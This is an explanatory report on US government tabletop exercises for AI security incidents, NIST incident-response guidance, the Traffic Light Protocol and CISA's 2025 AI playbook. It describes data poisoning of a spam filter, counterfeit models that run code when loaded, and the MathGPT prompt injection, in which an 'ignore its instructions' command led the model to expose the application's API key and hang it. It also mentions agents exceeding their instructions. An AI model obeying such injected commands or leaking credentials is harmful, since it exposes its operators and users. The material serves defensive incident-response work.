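# Government tabletop exercises for AI security incidents and the playbooks they produced

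## Tabletop exercises, incident response and the agencies involved

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which the people who would handle an emergency say what they would do as a fictional one unfolds, without touching real systems. Security teams use these exercises to rehearse their response to cyberattacks. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two tabletop exercises about attacks on artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and in January 2025 it published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook that came out of them. A playbook is a written procedure that sets out who does what, and who tells whom, when a given kind of incident occurs. These methods come from ordinary computer security, where the usual worry is an attacker. In October 2026 US agencies issued guidance on AI systems that themselves act outside their instructions, and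 it is not obvious how far the older methods apply to such cases.

### How a tabletop exercise runs

CISA publishes a kit for organisations that want to run their own exercises. The kit's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (CISA, 2021) lists fourteen steps, the first of which takes place at least three months before the exercise.

The planning team first decides what the organisation wants to find out or improve. Trainers complain that clients skip this step. Billy Hurley, writing for the trade outlet IT Brew, quotes Brian Donohue of the company Daylight Security on people who run an exercise because they heard it was a good idea and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". Howard Foard of the technology company Booz Allen gave Hurley an example of a usable objective for a technical team, which is to practise the documented response procedures and note where staff improvise. The planning team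 then writes a scenario and divides it into modules, each covering one stage of the story, with its own time slot and discussion questions. Members of the planning team do not play because they know the plot.

A facilitator describes the opening situation and then introduces injects, which are new pieces of information such as an alert or a news report. CISA calls these "situation updates" in its handbook. An inject may go to the whole room or to a single player. The players say how they would respond, and the facilitator presses them on whose job it is, what the plan calls for, who else needs to know, and how their decision will affect the other organisations taking part. Players need the authority to speak for the body they represent, since otherwise their answers don't commit it to anything. Evaluators write down what the players say and whether it matches the written plans.

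CISA's kit allots four hours to an informal, stress-free exercise in which the group need not cover every item. Some trainers want more disruption. Betsy Soehren Jones of the consultancy West Monroe, who runs exercises for energy companies, told Hurley that her injects range from a chief information officer stuck in an elevator to a cyberattack that coincides with a natural disaster.

In a hypothetical exercise, a hospital that uses an AI tool to sort chest X-rays into urgent and routine wants to find out, without running any software, whether staff know who may switch the tool off. In the first module, a radiologist reports that the tool has marked three plainly abnormal scans as routine, and the facilitator asks the players whom they would call. The second module opens with an inject for the IT manager alone, an email in which the vendor admits that someone tampered with the data behind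 the last update. This tests whether the IT manager tells the clinical director and whether anyone warns the other hospitals that bought the tool. In the third module, a journalist calls. By then the players have found a gap in the hospital's plan, which is that the IT manager expects the clinical director to decide on a shutdown, while the clinical director expects the vendor to.

Immediately after the exercise, the facilitator holds a debrief, called a hotwash. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006) wrote the *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards body. It suggests asking the players where they did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need changing. The answers and the evaluators' notes go into an after-action report with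 recommendations. For the hospital, the main recommendation would be to add a line to the plan naming the person who decides on a shutdown. The exercise changes the plan only if someone then adds that line.

Grance and colleagues distinguish tabletops from two more demanding events, functional exercises and tests. In a functional exercise, staff carry out their duties in a simulated environment, including sending notifications and setting up equipment. A test uses the real system, or something as close to it as possible, and produces measurements. For example, testers cut the power to a machine or time how long a chain of phone calls takes to reach everybody. A tabletop costs far less than either and is good at exposing confusion about who decides and who informs whom, but it gives no evidence that the technical measures work. If a player says that the vendor would restore last month's version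 of the model, the facilitator can ask how long that takes, but nobody can check the answer during the exercise.

The same guide warns that long, detailed scenarios tempt players to dissect the plot instead of working on the objectives, presumably more so when the technology is new to many of them. Grance and colleagues wrote the guide for single organisations and expressly excluded large events that involve several. CISA's AI exercises brought many agencies and companies together, which makes it harder to decide whose plan the players are exercising.

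### Incident response

Tabletop exercises rehearse incident response, the organised work of preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from security incidents. The standard US reference is NIST's Special Publication 800-61, which dates from 2004. NIST may revise it for AI, as Nelson (2026) outlined in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

The current edition is the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi et al., 2025), which takes its definition of an incident from federal statute. An incident is an event that, without lawful authority, endangers or is about to endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. A breach of law, security policy or acceptable-use rules, or the imminent threat of one, also counts.

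Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. An intruder breaches confidentiality by copying the parameters of the hospital's X-ray model (the numbers set during training) or by getting the model to reproduce patient records from its training data. Integrity means that nobody improperly alters the data or the system. An attacker breaches integrity by slipping mislabelled scans into the training set so that the model learns to classify a certain tumour as healthy. The damage may go unnoticed for a long time because the tool keeps running and looks normal. Availability means that the system works when authorised users need it. An attacker can deny availability by flooding the tool with requests until radiologists get no answer.

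The statutory definition does not require a human intruder, but all seven examples of incidents that Nelson and colleagues list involve an attacker, such as one who deploys ransomware or steals an administrator's credentials. Their recommendations are easiest to apply when there is an attacker to find and shut out.

The previous edition, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases. In preparation, an organisation writes its plan and trains its people. In detection and analysis, staff work out whether something unusual is an incident and how far it reaches. In containment, eradication and recovery, they stop the incident from spreading, remove its cause and restore the affected systems. In post-incident activity, they review the incident and use the lessons to prepare for the next one.

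Nelson and colleagues dropped this cycle as the main model because the conditions behind it had gone. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team usually finished with one in a day or two, so it made sense to treat the work as a separate job for separate people. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and an organisation that saves its lessons for the end shares them too late. The third revision therefore ties incident response to the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general scheme for managing security risk:

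- Govern: set the organisation's strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk.
- Identify: understand the current risks.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyse possible attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore what it damaged.

Detect, Respond and Recover make up the incident response itself, while the other functions cover broader work that also helps prepare for it. Improvement, a category within Identify, covers lessons learned from every function at any time. The old phases map onto the functions as follows.

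| Phase in the 2012 edition | Functions in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detection and analysis | Detect; Identify (improvement) |
| Containment, eradication and recovery | Respond, Recover; Identify (improvement) |
| Post-incident activity | Identify (improvement) |

NIST (2025) announced the final text on 3 April 2025, about three months after CISA published its AI playbook, so the four phases were still NIST's current model while CISA and its partners were writing the playbook. The new edition also leaves out much of the old how-to detail because Nelson and colleagues judged that it changes too often, and varies too much between organisations, for one static document. They suggest that organisations put their own procedures into playbooks, with concrete steps for a given situation.

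They also give organisations a practical reason to share what they know. A service provider with many customers may spot an attack on one and protect the rest before they notice anything. The provider often has privileged access to its customers' systems, so an attacker who compromises the provider may reach all of them.

### CISA and the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

In the United States, CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, organises much of this sharing. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, Congress did not intend the act of 16 November 2018 that established CISA to give the Secretary of Homeland Security new regulatory or enforcement authority.

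CISA's main channel to companies is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership of industry and government that dates from 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Reveals JCDC’s 2024 Cybersecurity Priorities*. Its legal basis is the U.S. Code section *Joint cyber planning office*, which Congress enacted on 1 January 2021. The section sets up an office inside CISA to write cyber defence plans covering public bodies and private companies, though it does not use the name JCDC. The office includes representatives of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, the FBI, US Cyber Command, the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It must regularly consult state governments, operators of critical systems and private companies.

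Congress also told the office to facilitate exercises of its plans and to develop scenarios for them based on adversary threats, weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the consequences of its failure. This is the statutory basis for a tabletop exercise. That section of the law does not require companies to join, share information or follow a plan, so an exercise under it depends on invited companies choosing to take part.

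JCDC.AI is JCDC's AI group. In a press release on one of the 2024 exercises, CISA described JCDC.AI as a planning effort meant to build a working community of AI providers, AI security vendors and critical infrastructure operators.

### The Traffic Light Protocol

A company that has just been breached may hesitate to tell the government, let alone its competitors, if it cannot control who else finds out. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) addresses this by having whoever shares information give it a colour label that shows how far recipients may pass it on. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol and released the current version, 2.0, in August 2022.

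| Label | Where the recipient may pass the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nowhere; in a meeting, it stays with those present |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Within the recipient's own organisation, to those who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Within the organisation and to its clients, to those who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Within the recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anywhere |

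Some effects of the rules may surprise newcomers. In the worked cases of CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), a security company that receives an AMBER warning may forward it to clients who need it, but a client that receives one may not send it to its own security provider without asking the source. A government agency may pass AMBER information to national security partner agencies and regional governments that need it, re-marked as AMBER+STRICT so that they do not share it further. A company that does not want its report shared this way has to add a caveat or choose a stricter label. Recipients of AMBER+STRICT information may still use it to protect outsiders, as long as they keep the document itself within their organization.

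TLP relies on trust because its labels have no legal force. They do not override freedom-of-information laws or the 2015 information-sharing law, which separately gives certain protections to threat data that companies share with federal agencies. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) commits the US government to following the labels on information that companies and individuals volunteer, unless doing so conflicts with existing law or policy.

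### From general playbooks to an AI exercise

In 2021, before it turned to AI, CISA issued two playbooks for federal agencies, one for responding to incidents and one for responding to software vulnerabilities. Nelson and colleagues still refer readers to them as examples.

AI came onto the agenda on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. CISA published its own plan two weeks later. *CISA Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (CISA, 2023) lists five lines of effort: using AI responsibly in its own work, assuring the security of AI systems, protecting critical infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, working with other agencies, foreign partners and the public, and building AI expertise among its staff. Attacks on AI systems and attacks using AI thus fell under separate headings from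 the start. In its published answers to questions about the roadmap, CISA said that it would use JCDC's planning authorities to prepare for AI incidents, and that tabletop exercises with JCDC.AI in 2024 would contribute to a draft playbook.

CISA's *Priorities of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative for 2024* (2024), released on 12 February, placed AI under the last of JCDC's three priorities, anticipating emerging technology and its risks. The other two were defending against advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-resourced groups that stay inside a network for long periods) and raising the baseline of security for critical infrastructure. CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities* commits JCDC to reducing the likelihood and impact of AI-related threats and vulnerabilities to critical infrastructure providers. CyberScoop noted that JCDC had faced recent criticism when it took on this work. The first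 AI exercise followed in June.

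## The two AI exercises of 2024

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 people met at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, and spent four hours talking through a fictional cyberattack involving AI. CISA called it the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on responding to AI security incidents. JCDC ran the session, CISA's director Jen Easterly opened it, and Brett Leatherman of the FBI's Cyber Division closed it. In September, JCDC held a second exercise at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers.

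### The players in Reston

CISA named thirteen companies that took part in the June exercise. OpenAI develops AI models, Nvidia designs the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon Web Services rent out computing power. Cranium, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence sell products for securing AI systems. The others were Cisco, IBM, Palantir, Palo Alto Networks and Scale AI. CISA also mentioned "other leading technology firms" without naming them, and CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* puts the total at 15 companies.

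The government participants were the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Defense and Justice Departments and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. CyberScoop also lists the Cyber National Mission Force, part of US Cyber Command. The national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom observed.

CISA's list of participants includes no banks, hospitals or utilities. The participants were mostly firms that build, host or protect AI, with few of the ordinary buyers who would have to notice when an AI product started behaving abnormally. CISA knew of the gap and announced in June that the next exercise would include companies that integrate AI into US critical infrastructure.

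### Objectives and scope

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's web page on the exercises, gives four primary objectives for the pair:

- Explore opportunities to share information about cyber incidents that involve an AI-enabled system.
- Examine how companies respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what their best practices are.
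- Identify where companies and government should improve their AI incident response plans, their information sharing and their resilience during and after a significant AI incident.
- Assess what the federal government, industry and international participants can do, need and give priority to when they share information and work together on such incidents.

Three of the four concern information sharing, and none sets a standard by which players could pass or fail, such as a deadline for telling other customers about a fault. That is understandable for June, when there was no AI playbook yet and the planners needed material for one.

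CISA described the aim as capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents". The objectives do not define where conventional incidents end, nor do they define the terms they use for other incidents: a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system, a multistage AI incident and a significant AI incident. Clayton Romans, then associate director of JCDC, gave CyberScoop a working definition: an incident may jeopardise an AI system itself or threaten another system that an AI has created. He presented the definition as unfinished. Part of the work, he said, was establishing "the lexicon and the understanding" with companies new to the field and connecting them with JCDC's older partners.

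Neither branch covers a criminal who uses a chatbot to write better phishing emails against an ordinary company, a kind of attack that CISA's 2023 roadmap had placed under a separate heading. Although the exercise was about attacks against AI, the players evidently also discussed attacks that use it. In Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), Romans said that hackers could use AI tools to make their attacks faster and larger. Kyle Wilhoit, director of threat research at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, said that the players had speculated about future attack methods "leveraging AI".

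### The scenario, from Day 1 to Day 64

Axios reported on 17 June that CISA had not disclosed the simulated incident, and called this standard practice for tabletops. By the following day, CISA had published the scenario document, and an analyst at WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, had directed members to it in *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). Other organisations could therefore reuse the plot, which has three modules and runs from Day 1 to Day 64.

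CISA told CyberScoop the themes of the discussion but not the plot. Players were to work out what makes an incident AI-related, what kinds of information they would need to share, and how industry and government could best work together. The plot makes all three questions hard to answer.

One thread concerns a mail filter called Spam-A-Less, whose makers turn out to have trained it on a poisoned dataset. The method is the same as with the mislabelled X-ray scans. An attacker adds messages like those they plan to send later, labelled as legitimate, and the finished filter lets similar messages through while still blocking ordinary spam.

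Each party to such an incident has different evidence. Customers see suspicious mail arriving but cannot inspect the training data, and the vendor, which can, may not know of the problem until they complain. The dataset's publisher may also have supplied developers the vendor does not know about, whose products have the same flaw. It is hard to say who should handle the incident or who has a duty to warn whom. This made the case a good choice for planners who wanted to find out where companies might usefully share information.

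Recovery is also unusual because restoring a recent backup of the filter doesn't help if that version was trained on the same data. The vendor has to either find and remove the bad records and retrain the filter, or go back to a version that predates the poisoned dataset. Meanwhile, customers have to decide whether a filter that misses some of what it should catch is better than none.

In another thread, staff download a counterfeit AI model that leaks company data, which is a breach of confidentiality. Almost anyone can upload files to public libraries of AI models, and a counterfeit can copy the name and description of a well-known model. Some common model formats also allow a file to run code when a user loads it, so a counterfeit may work as the user expected while copying data from their machine. Software developers have long faced the same trick with counterfeit code packages. The new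 element for a security team may be that the person who installed the counterfeit works in marketing or finance and does not think of a model as software.

The two threads test how the company responds when its incentives to report differ. In the Spam-A-Less thread, a vendor made the mistake, and the company, as its customer, has every reason to complain. In the counterfeit model thread, the company's own staff let the data out, so reporting it to the government, or to a room that includes competitors and clients, has a downside for the company.

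Government players did not join the game until Module 3, most likely because the second objective was to examine how companies respond. Real AI incidents begin inside a company or at its supplier, before any agency knows that anything is wrong. With officials absent from the first two modules, the companies had to rely on their own procedures, and the planners could see when a company would decide to call the government and how certain it would be by then. If the FBI had played from Day 1, the companies would not have had to decide whether to involve it. But the officials got little practice with the early stage, when a company calls with an unconfirmed suspicion and wants to know whether anyone else has seen the same thing.

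The scenario also includes an "autonomous defense agent", AI software that protects a network without waiting for a person to approve each step. The agent is a victim and never acts on its own account. All the harm comes from an adversary who tampers with AI products or passes off a fake one. The players could therefore treat every event as a conventional security incident, with an intruder to trace and shut out. They did not have to decide who may stop an agent that nobody has attacked and that is using access its owner gave it.

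### The San Francisco exercise

The September exercise was larger, with more than 90 experts from the US government, the financial sector, technology companies and leading AI developers, according to its host, Scale AI. The players worked through an incident in the financial sector. This time CISA used the exercise to test a draft of the playbook on AI companies and on critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their operations. Few such users of AI had attended the exercise in Reston.

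Much less is public about this exercise than about the June one. In September 2025, CISA's page for the series still listed a scenario document only for Reston, and none for San Francisco appears to have come out since. Outsiders know that the incident concerned finance, but not what went wrong, which parts of the draft the players used, or whether those parts helped. These details matter more than those missing for June, because the September players had a draft playbook that could turn out to be unclear or unworkable, whereas the June players had no AI playbook to follow.

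When the playbook appeared in January 2025, CISA quoted Easterly crediting the insights of about 150 AI specialists who took part in the two exercises. That figure is consistent with the separate counts of more than 50 and more than 90, but some people were probably counted twice. Scale AI took part in the June exercise and hosted the September one. Hyrum Anderson, whom CISA quoted in June as chief technology officer of Robust Intelligence, was a Cisco employee by January, and Cisco credited him with taking part in the exercises and contributing to the playbook.

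### What participants reported

Most public comment by participants came through CISA's own press releases. The June release quotes executives from ten companies, who all welcome the exercise but name no weakness that it exposed. Some of the statements seem to have been written before the exercise took place. Jonathan Dambrot, chief executive of Cranium, refers to "the insights we will gain" in a release issued the day after it. The five executives quoted in January praise the playbook just as warmly, but none mentions a passage that changed because of an exercise. These quotations show little more than the companies' willingness to associate themselves with the effort.

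Romans was more specific, telling Axios that the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact in the private sector during an AI incident and had helped companies learn whom to contact in government. This modest result is believable, since several of the companies were new to JCDC and a four-hour meeting is long enough to identify contacts.

Omar Santos, a security engineer at Cisco, drew several lessons from the June exercise on his company's blog. He wrote that organisations need ways to exchange information quickly and securely early in an incident, and that companies and government need to build trust beforehand. Companies must also secure the supply chain through which they obtain AI, because attackers increasingly target open-source models and software libraries. He recommended regular tabletop exercises and playbooks that their owners keep revising. The planners had written a supply-chain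 attack into the scenario, in which both the poisoned dataset and the counterfeit model reach victims through suppliers, so the supply-chain lesson reflects their choice of plot more than the state of the industry.

In Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, published the same day as the playbook, Santos wrote that the September exercise had ensured the playbook was "practical, actionable, and aligned with real-world challenges". He gave no example of an instruction that the players tried and either found workable or corrected.

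The most probing account is a participant's short personal post, *Thoughts*. The participant supports JCDC.AI, thinks CISA ran the exercise very well and wants more exercises, but doubts the question it was based on. The participant argues that "information sharing" is too broad a problem to solve because it covers many kinds of information and many pairs of sender and recipient, and that the useful questions are what a particular organisation lacks and what would induce someone else to provide it. The obstacle may be that companies already have channels but judge that the risks of using them exceed the benefits.

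The participant thinks the group's composition makes this worse, because a broad collaborative can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. A company may also be willing to tell the Defense Department something it would hesitate to tell the Justice Department, which has a different mission and legal powers. Even within one company or agency, people have different incentives to take part. The participant concludes that membership of a single collaborative is too coarse a basis for sharing, and that organisations may need finer rules on who receives what and what the sender removes first. Traffic Light Protocol labels supply some of these rules, but they don't give a company a reason to send the report.

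The counterfeit-model thread illustrates the objection. Suppose the leaking company's cloud provider, two of its customers and a rival are all JCDC partners. Reporting the leak would help the group by warning others who may have downloaded the same file. The company itself would gain little, since its own data is already gone, and it would risk alarming its customers. In a tabletop, a player can say "we would notify our partners" without committing the company to anything, and everybody in the room hopes to hear that answer.

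The same participant asks whether an AI security incident is really different from an ordinary one. *Thoughts* tentatively answers that AI is a technique people will apply in more and more fields, and that those fields' existing procedures are sturdy enough to absorb it, even if it makes events move faster. Participants who spoke to Axios took the opposite view, that an attack on an AI-enabled system calls for a different playbook from the typical hack. Scale AI's account falls between them. The company describes AI security as layers, with the model at the centre and, on the outside, the points where a business connects the model to its existing software and data. It argues that older security practice has most to offer at the outer layers.

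The scenario partly supports each side. A counterfeit model that copies files is close to familiar malware, and little of the response depends on AI. The security team isolates the machines, blocks the outgoing traffic, works out which files were taken and warns others about the counterfeit. The poisoned filter is less like malware because the flaw is in what the filter has learned, so the security team has no malicious file to delete. Somebody has to trace training data, which security teams rarely do, and the people able to do it usually work for the vendor. AI-specific instructions are therefore needed more when an attack reaches the model's training than when a model is only the bait.

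### What a discussion can show about readiness

No after-action report on either AI exercise appears to be public, though CISA published one the same year for a different exercise. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) covers the April 2024 edition of the agency's large national cyber exercise, which takes place every two years. It lasted three days and involved over 2,200 people from more than 200 organisations, among them 35 federal departments and agencies, 13 states and 11 partner nations. It was a functional exercise, in which players responded from their own workplaces while a control team at CISA's headquarters sent them details of the simulated attack and a simulated social media platform showed the public's reactions.

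The Cyber Storm report presents eight findings based on observers' records, questionnaires, debriefs and two evaluation meetings held after play ended. Each finding is followed by recommendations from participants. Many cloud customers were surprised that their providers can see little of what customers keep there, which limits how much the providers can help in an incident. Participants did not understand well how federal agencies coordinate during a significant incident, although national plans and policies define this. They wanted simpler rules for reporting to the government, and CISA concluded that companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared information more widely and quickly.

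That last finding supports the doubt in *Thoughts*. The two sources are independent, and both suggest that incentives decide whether companies report, whatever channels exist. Another finding supports CISA's approach in Reston. Participants in Cyber Storm considered established relationships the key to effective coordination, even in a field as automated as this one. If they are right, learning whom to call was a real gain, though it lasts only while those people stay in their jobs.

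Cyber Storm and the AI exercises are only partly comparable. Congress has authorised Cyber Storm as the national cyber exercise, and it has more time and people than a four-hour meeting can have. Its evidence is also largely observation and opinion, and does not show how quickly one organisation's warning reached another. Companies may speak more candidly in a small session if they know that no report will follow. Still, CISA published Cyber Storm's findings in general terms, and could have done the same for the two AI sessions, whose main product was guidance for the public.

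CISA also used tabletops as preparation for Cyber Storm. Before the main event, the organisers held three seminars and three tabletop exercises to teach participants how exercises work, review good practice and prepare them for live play. The AI exercises of 2024 went from one tabletop to a second and then to publication, without a functional exercise.

A tabletop exercise is better at exposing gaps in response arrangements than at showing that the arrangements work. If nobody in the room knows who would tell the other customers of Spam-A-Less about the poisoned data, four hours are enough to prove that the arrangements have a gap. A success shows only that the right people, sitting together and warned in advance, could describe a sensible response.

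The Reston exercise could show what the players would do once they knew about an attack, for example, but not how long a real company would take to find out. *Thoughts*, written by a participant, holds that defenders make most of their progress in detection, by assuming that an attacker will get in and cutting the time needed to notice, contain and recover. The planners had fixed the scenario's dates in advance, so the players' skill could not shorten the delays. The exercise also could not show whether anyone is able to trace a poisoned record through a training set, since nobody had a training set to search.

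The exercise was also limited by its scale, since four hours divided among 50 people leaves each less than five minutes, even before subtracting the opening and closing remarks. A player can state a procedure in that time, but the facilitator can hardly trace it to the person who would carry it out. The players also didn't represent the wider economy. They were volunteers from companies with large security staffs or a business in AI security. A small water utility that buys the same mail filter might not have anybody to send, so good answers in Reston would be little evidence of how well that utility would respond.

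Another weakness of the September test was that some of the people trying out the draft playbook had helped write it, so they already knew what its instructions were supposed to mean. A stricter test would have given the draft to companies that had never seen it, run the same scenario with a comparable group that had no playbook, and checked whether the first group warned more of the right people. Two groups would be too few for precise measurements, but the test would quickly reveal any instruction that readers regularly misunderstood.

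The exercises were best suited to producing a list of failures, such as questions nobody could answer, cases where two companies each expected the other to act, and sentences in the draft that players read in opposite ways. If CISA drew up such a list, it has not published it. The playbook is the only detailed public product of the two sessions, and readers cannot tell which of its instructions the players tried out, which ones CISA rewrote after San Francisco, and which never came up.

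## The AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook of January 2025

CISA wrote the playbook with federal, foreign and private partners and published it on 14 January 2025. The 33-page document is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. It is for AI providers, developers and adopters (organisations that use AI made by others). CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) condenses it to eleven pages, the last six of which are a tear-off checklist for reporting an incident or a vulnerability.

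The press release CISA issued the same day quotes contributors from Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. All of these companies except Stability AI, which develops image-generating models, sell security products, so they stand to gain if customers come to see attacks on AI as a distinct kind of problem.

The playbook is voluntary. According to the fact sheet, it creates no policies or requirements and overrides no existing legal duty. A bank that has to report a breach to its regulator must still do so, even if it also tells CISA.

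### What counts as an AI cybersecurity incident

Users first have to decide whether the playbook covers an event. CISA's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident is an occurrence that, "without lawful authority", jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, any other system that the AI system enables or creates, or information stored on any of these systems.

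The part of the definition about systems that an AI creates is broad. If a hospital's programmers use an AI coding assistant to write appointment software, and a hacker later breaks into that software, the breach arguably counts as an AI cybersecurity incident even though nobody attacked the assistant. As more programmers use such tools, this part of the definition covers a growing share of everyday security incidents.

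CISA had worded the scope of the June 2024 exercise differently. It later added the phrase "without lawful authority" and dropped the threshold of a disruption that requires intervention.

Without the threshold, the definition covers less disruptive events. Stealing a copy of the X-ray model's parameters disrupts nothing, and the poisoned Spam-A-Less filter still blocked ordinary spam, so under the June wording a company could have argued that it had nothing to report in either case. The broader definition makes sense in a document about sharing information, because an unnecessary report does little harm, while a late one may leave other users of the same dataset exposed. An incident response plan does need a threshold, because somebody has to decide when to call in the people who can shut a system down.

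The added phrase narrows the definition again and aligns it with the federal statute that NIST also follows. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the X-ray tool, trained on images from the old one, starts to miss tumours, no AI cybersecurity incident has occurred, because nobody has acted unlawfully. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is harder to classify, because its owner usually gave it the access it uses.

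The playbook also does not cover fairness, ethics, or AI safety, which includes "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment". CISA tells organisations to deal with threats to life or property promptly under their own procedures.

For the hospital, this splits one event in two. The IT manager can report the tampering with the vendor's training data to JCDC as an AI cybersecurity incident, while the hospital's patient-safety staff deal with the patients whose urgent scans waited in the routine queue. This division is reasonable, since CISA has no special expertise in medicine. But the two groups need the same evidence, especially the list of wrongly sorted scans, and the playbook leaves it to the hospital to connect them. The reporting checklist reflects the same exclusion, as its examples of harm are financial and reputational.

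### What CISA asks organisations to share

CISA wants its JCDC partners to share information "early and often" because AI systems are complex, and it can be difficult to identify a security issue in one and trace the root cause. CISA distinguishes routine sharing, which it calls proactive, from sharing about a particular incident or vulnerability.

Proactive sharing covers malicious activity, trends, pre-release publications and assessments. A cloud company might notice dozens of new accounts trying the same trick to make its chatbot reveal confidential text. One such attempt is malicious activity, and a rise in attempts over several weeks is a trend. A pre-release publication is a report that a security company, for example, has written but not yet published. Partners who see it early can fix any flaw it describes before attackers read about it. An assessment adds a judgement about what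 the observations mean. CISA hopes this sharing will help detect threats earlier, but a busy company can put it off more easily than other kinds because nothing has gone wrong yet.

Anyone reporting an incident or a vulnerability works through the longer checklist, which has nine headings and 59 entries. It begins with whether the report concerns an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or merely suspicious activity, whether the reporter has the information first-hand, and how confident the reporter is. CISA accepts unconfirmed suspicions and incomplete answers, which encourages the early, uncertain calls that officials in Reston had little chance to practise.

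The remaining headings cover how the organisation detected the problem, which vulnerabilities the attacker used, which AI components and users it affected, its wider effects, what the organisation has done about it, who the attacker may be, and supporting technical data. The number of entries under each heading gives some indication of CISA's priorities. The heading on the attacker has the most, with eleven entries ranging from the attacker's identity to efforts to erase traces. The heading on mitigation has three, covering its status, its category, and the technique used, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version.

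JCDC partners email the completed checklist, and organisations outside JCDC may use the same address. Both can instead use CISA's encrypted web forms, but partners who do so should also email a JCDC representative. Attack demonstrations that are not yet public should go on the vulnerability form because they are sensitive. Information Security Media Group, a trade publisher, concluded that the playbook mainly directs organisations to these CISA web pages.

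### The MathGPT example

The playbook includes a completed form based on an attack on a small web application called MathGPT. The case comes from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the non-profit research organisation MITRE started with Microsoft in 2020. When MITRE (2023) announced new case studies, it described them as incidents from that year that users or security researchers had discovered.

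Users typed a maths question into MathGPT, which passed it to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Such models were poor at exact arithmetic but better at writing programs that do it, so GPT-3 turned the question into Python code. MathGPT then ran the code and displayed the answer (AI Vulnerability Database [AVID], 2023).

MathGPT was vulnerable because it ran whatever code the model returned. PromptRiskDB's *Achieving Code Execution in MathGPT via Prompt Injection*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS record, describes the attack in nine steps. The tester, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, suspected from the application's output that it executed the model's code directly. He checked this with a harmless prompt injection, a command placed in text that the model should treat as data, which told the model to ignore its instructions and print "Hello World". He then asked for code that displays all environment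 variables, the settings a program reads from the computer it runs on. These included the key that MathGPT used to pay for GPT-3. When another prompt told the model to "compute forever", it wrote an infinite loop, and the application hung until its server restarted.

The table goes through the checklist with what these public records contain.

| Checklist heading | What CISA asks for, in brief | MathGPT, from the public records |
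|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident, attempt or vulnerability; source; confidence | A vulnerability that a tester exploited and confirmed; no number in the public catalogue of known software flaws |
| First detection | Way in, detection method, technical traces, times | Prompts typed into a public web page; the tester disclosed them to the MathGPT and Streamlit teams |
| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers exploit, flaws of critical concern, public demonstrations | The application ran model-written code and left its key readable |
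| Affected AI artefacts and systems | Model, developer, connected platforms, libraries, configuration | GPT-3, connected to a Python interpreter, in an application built with the Streamlit toolkit |
| Affected users or victims | Who, where, how many, what they lost, how severe | MathGPT's operator, whose key the tester could read; no count of users |
| Broader impacts | Spread, effects on business and suppliers | The application stopped responding; an attacker could have used up its budget for GPT-3 |
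| Mitigations | Status, category, technique | The teams filtered some prompts and replaced the key |
| Attribution | Identity, methods, tools, confidence | A named tester; prompt injection |
| Technical data and analysis | Prompts and responses, novelty, links to earlier attacks | The prompts and the code they produced |

CISA's own version is less detailed. It marks some fields "Unknown/Not Willing to Share" and leaves out the filtering and the new key, although AVID had published both in March 2023. The gaps are useful because they show nervous companies that CISA will accept a partial report, but "Unknown" and "Not Willing to Share" should be separate answers. CISA may be able to help a company that doesn't know how many users an attack affected, while a company that knows but won't say needs a reason to trust the recipient. Separating the answers would take reporters no extra effort and,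 over many reports, would show CISA which questions companies refuse to answer.

The missing mitigations matter more, since other operators of similar applications would look for them first. Replacing the key ends the immediate exposure. Filtering prompts is a weaker fix than running the model's code somewhere that holds no keys, because an attacker can rephrase a request. If a report omits the fix, readers cannot notice such differences.

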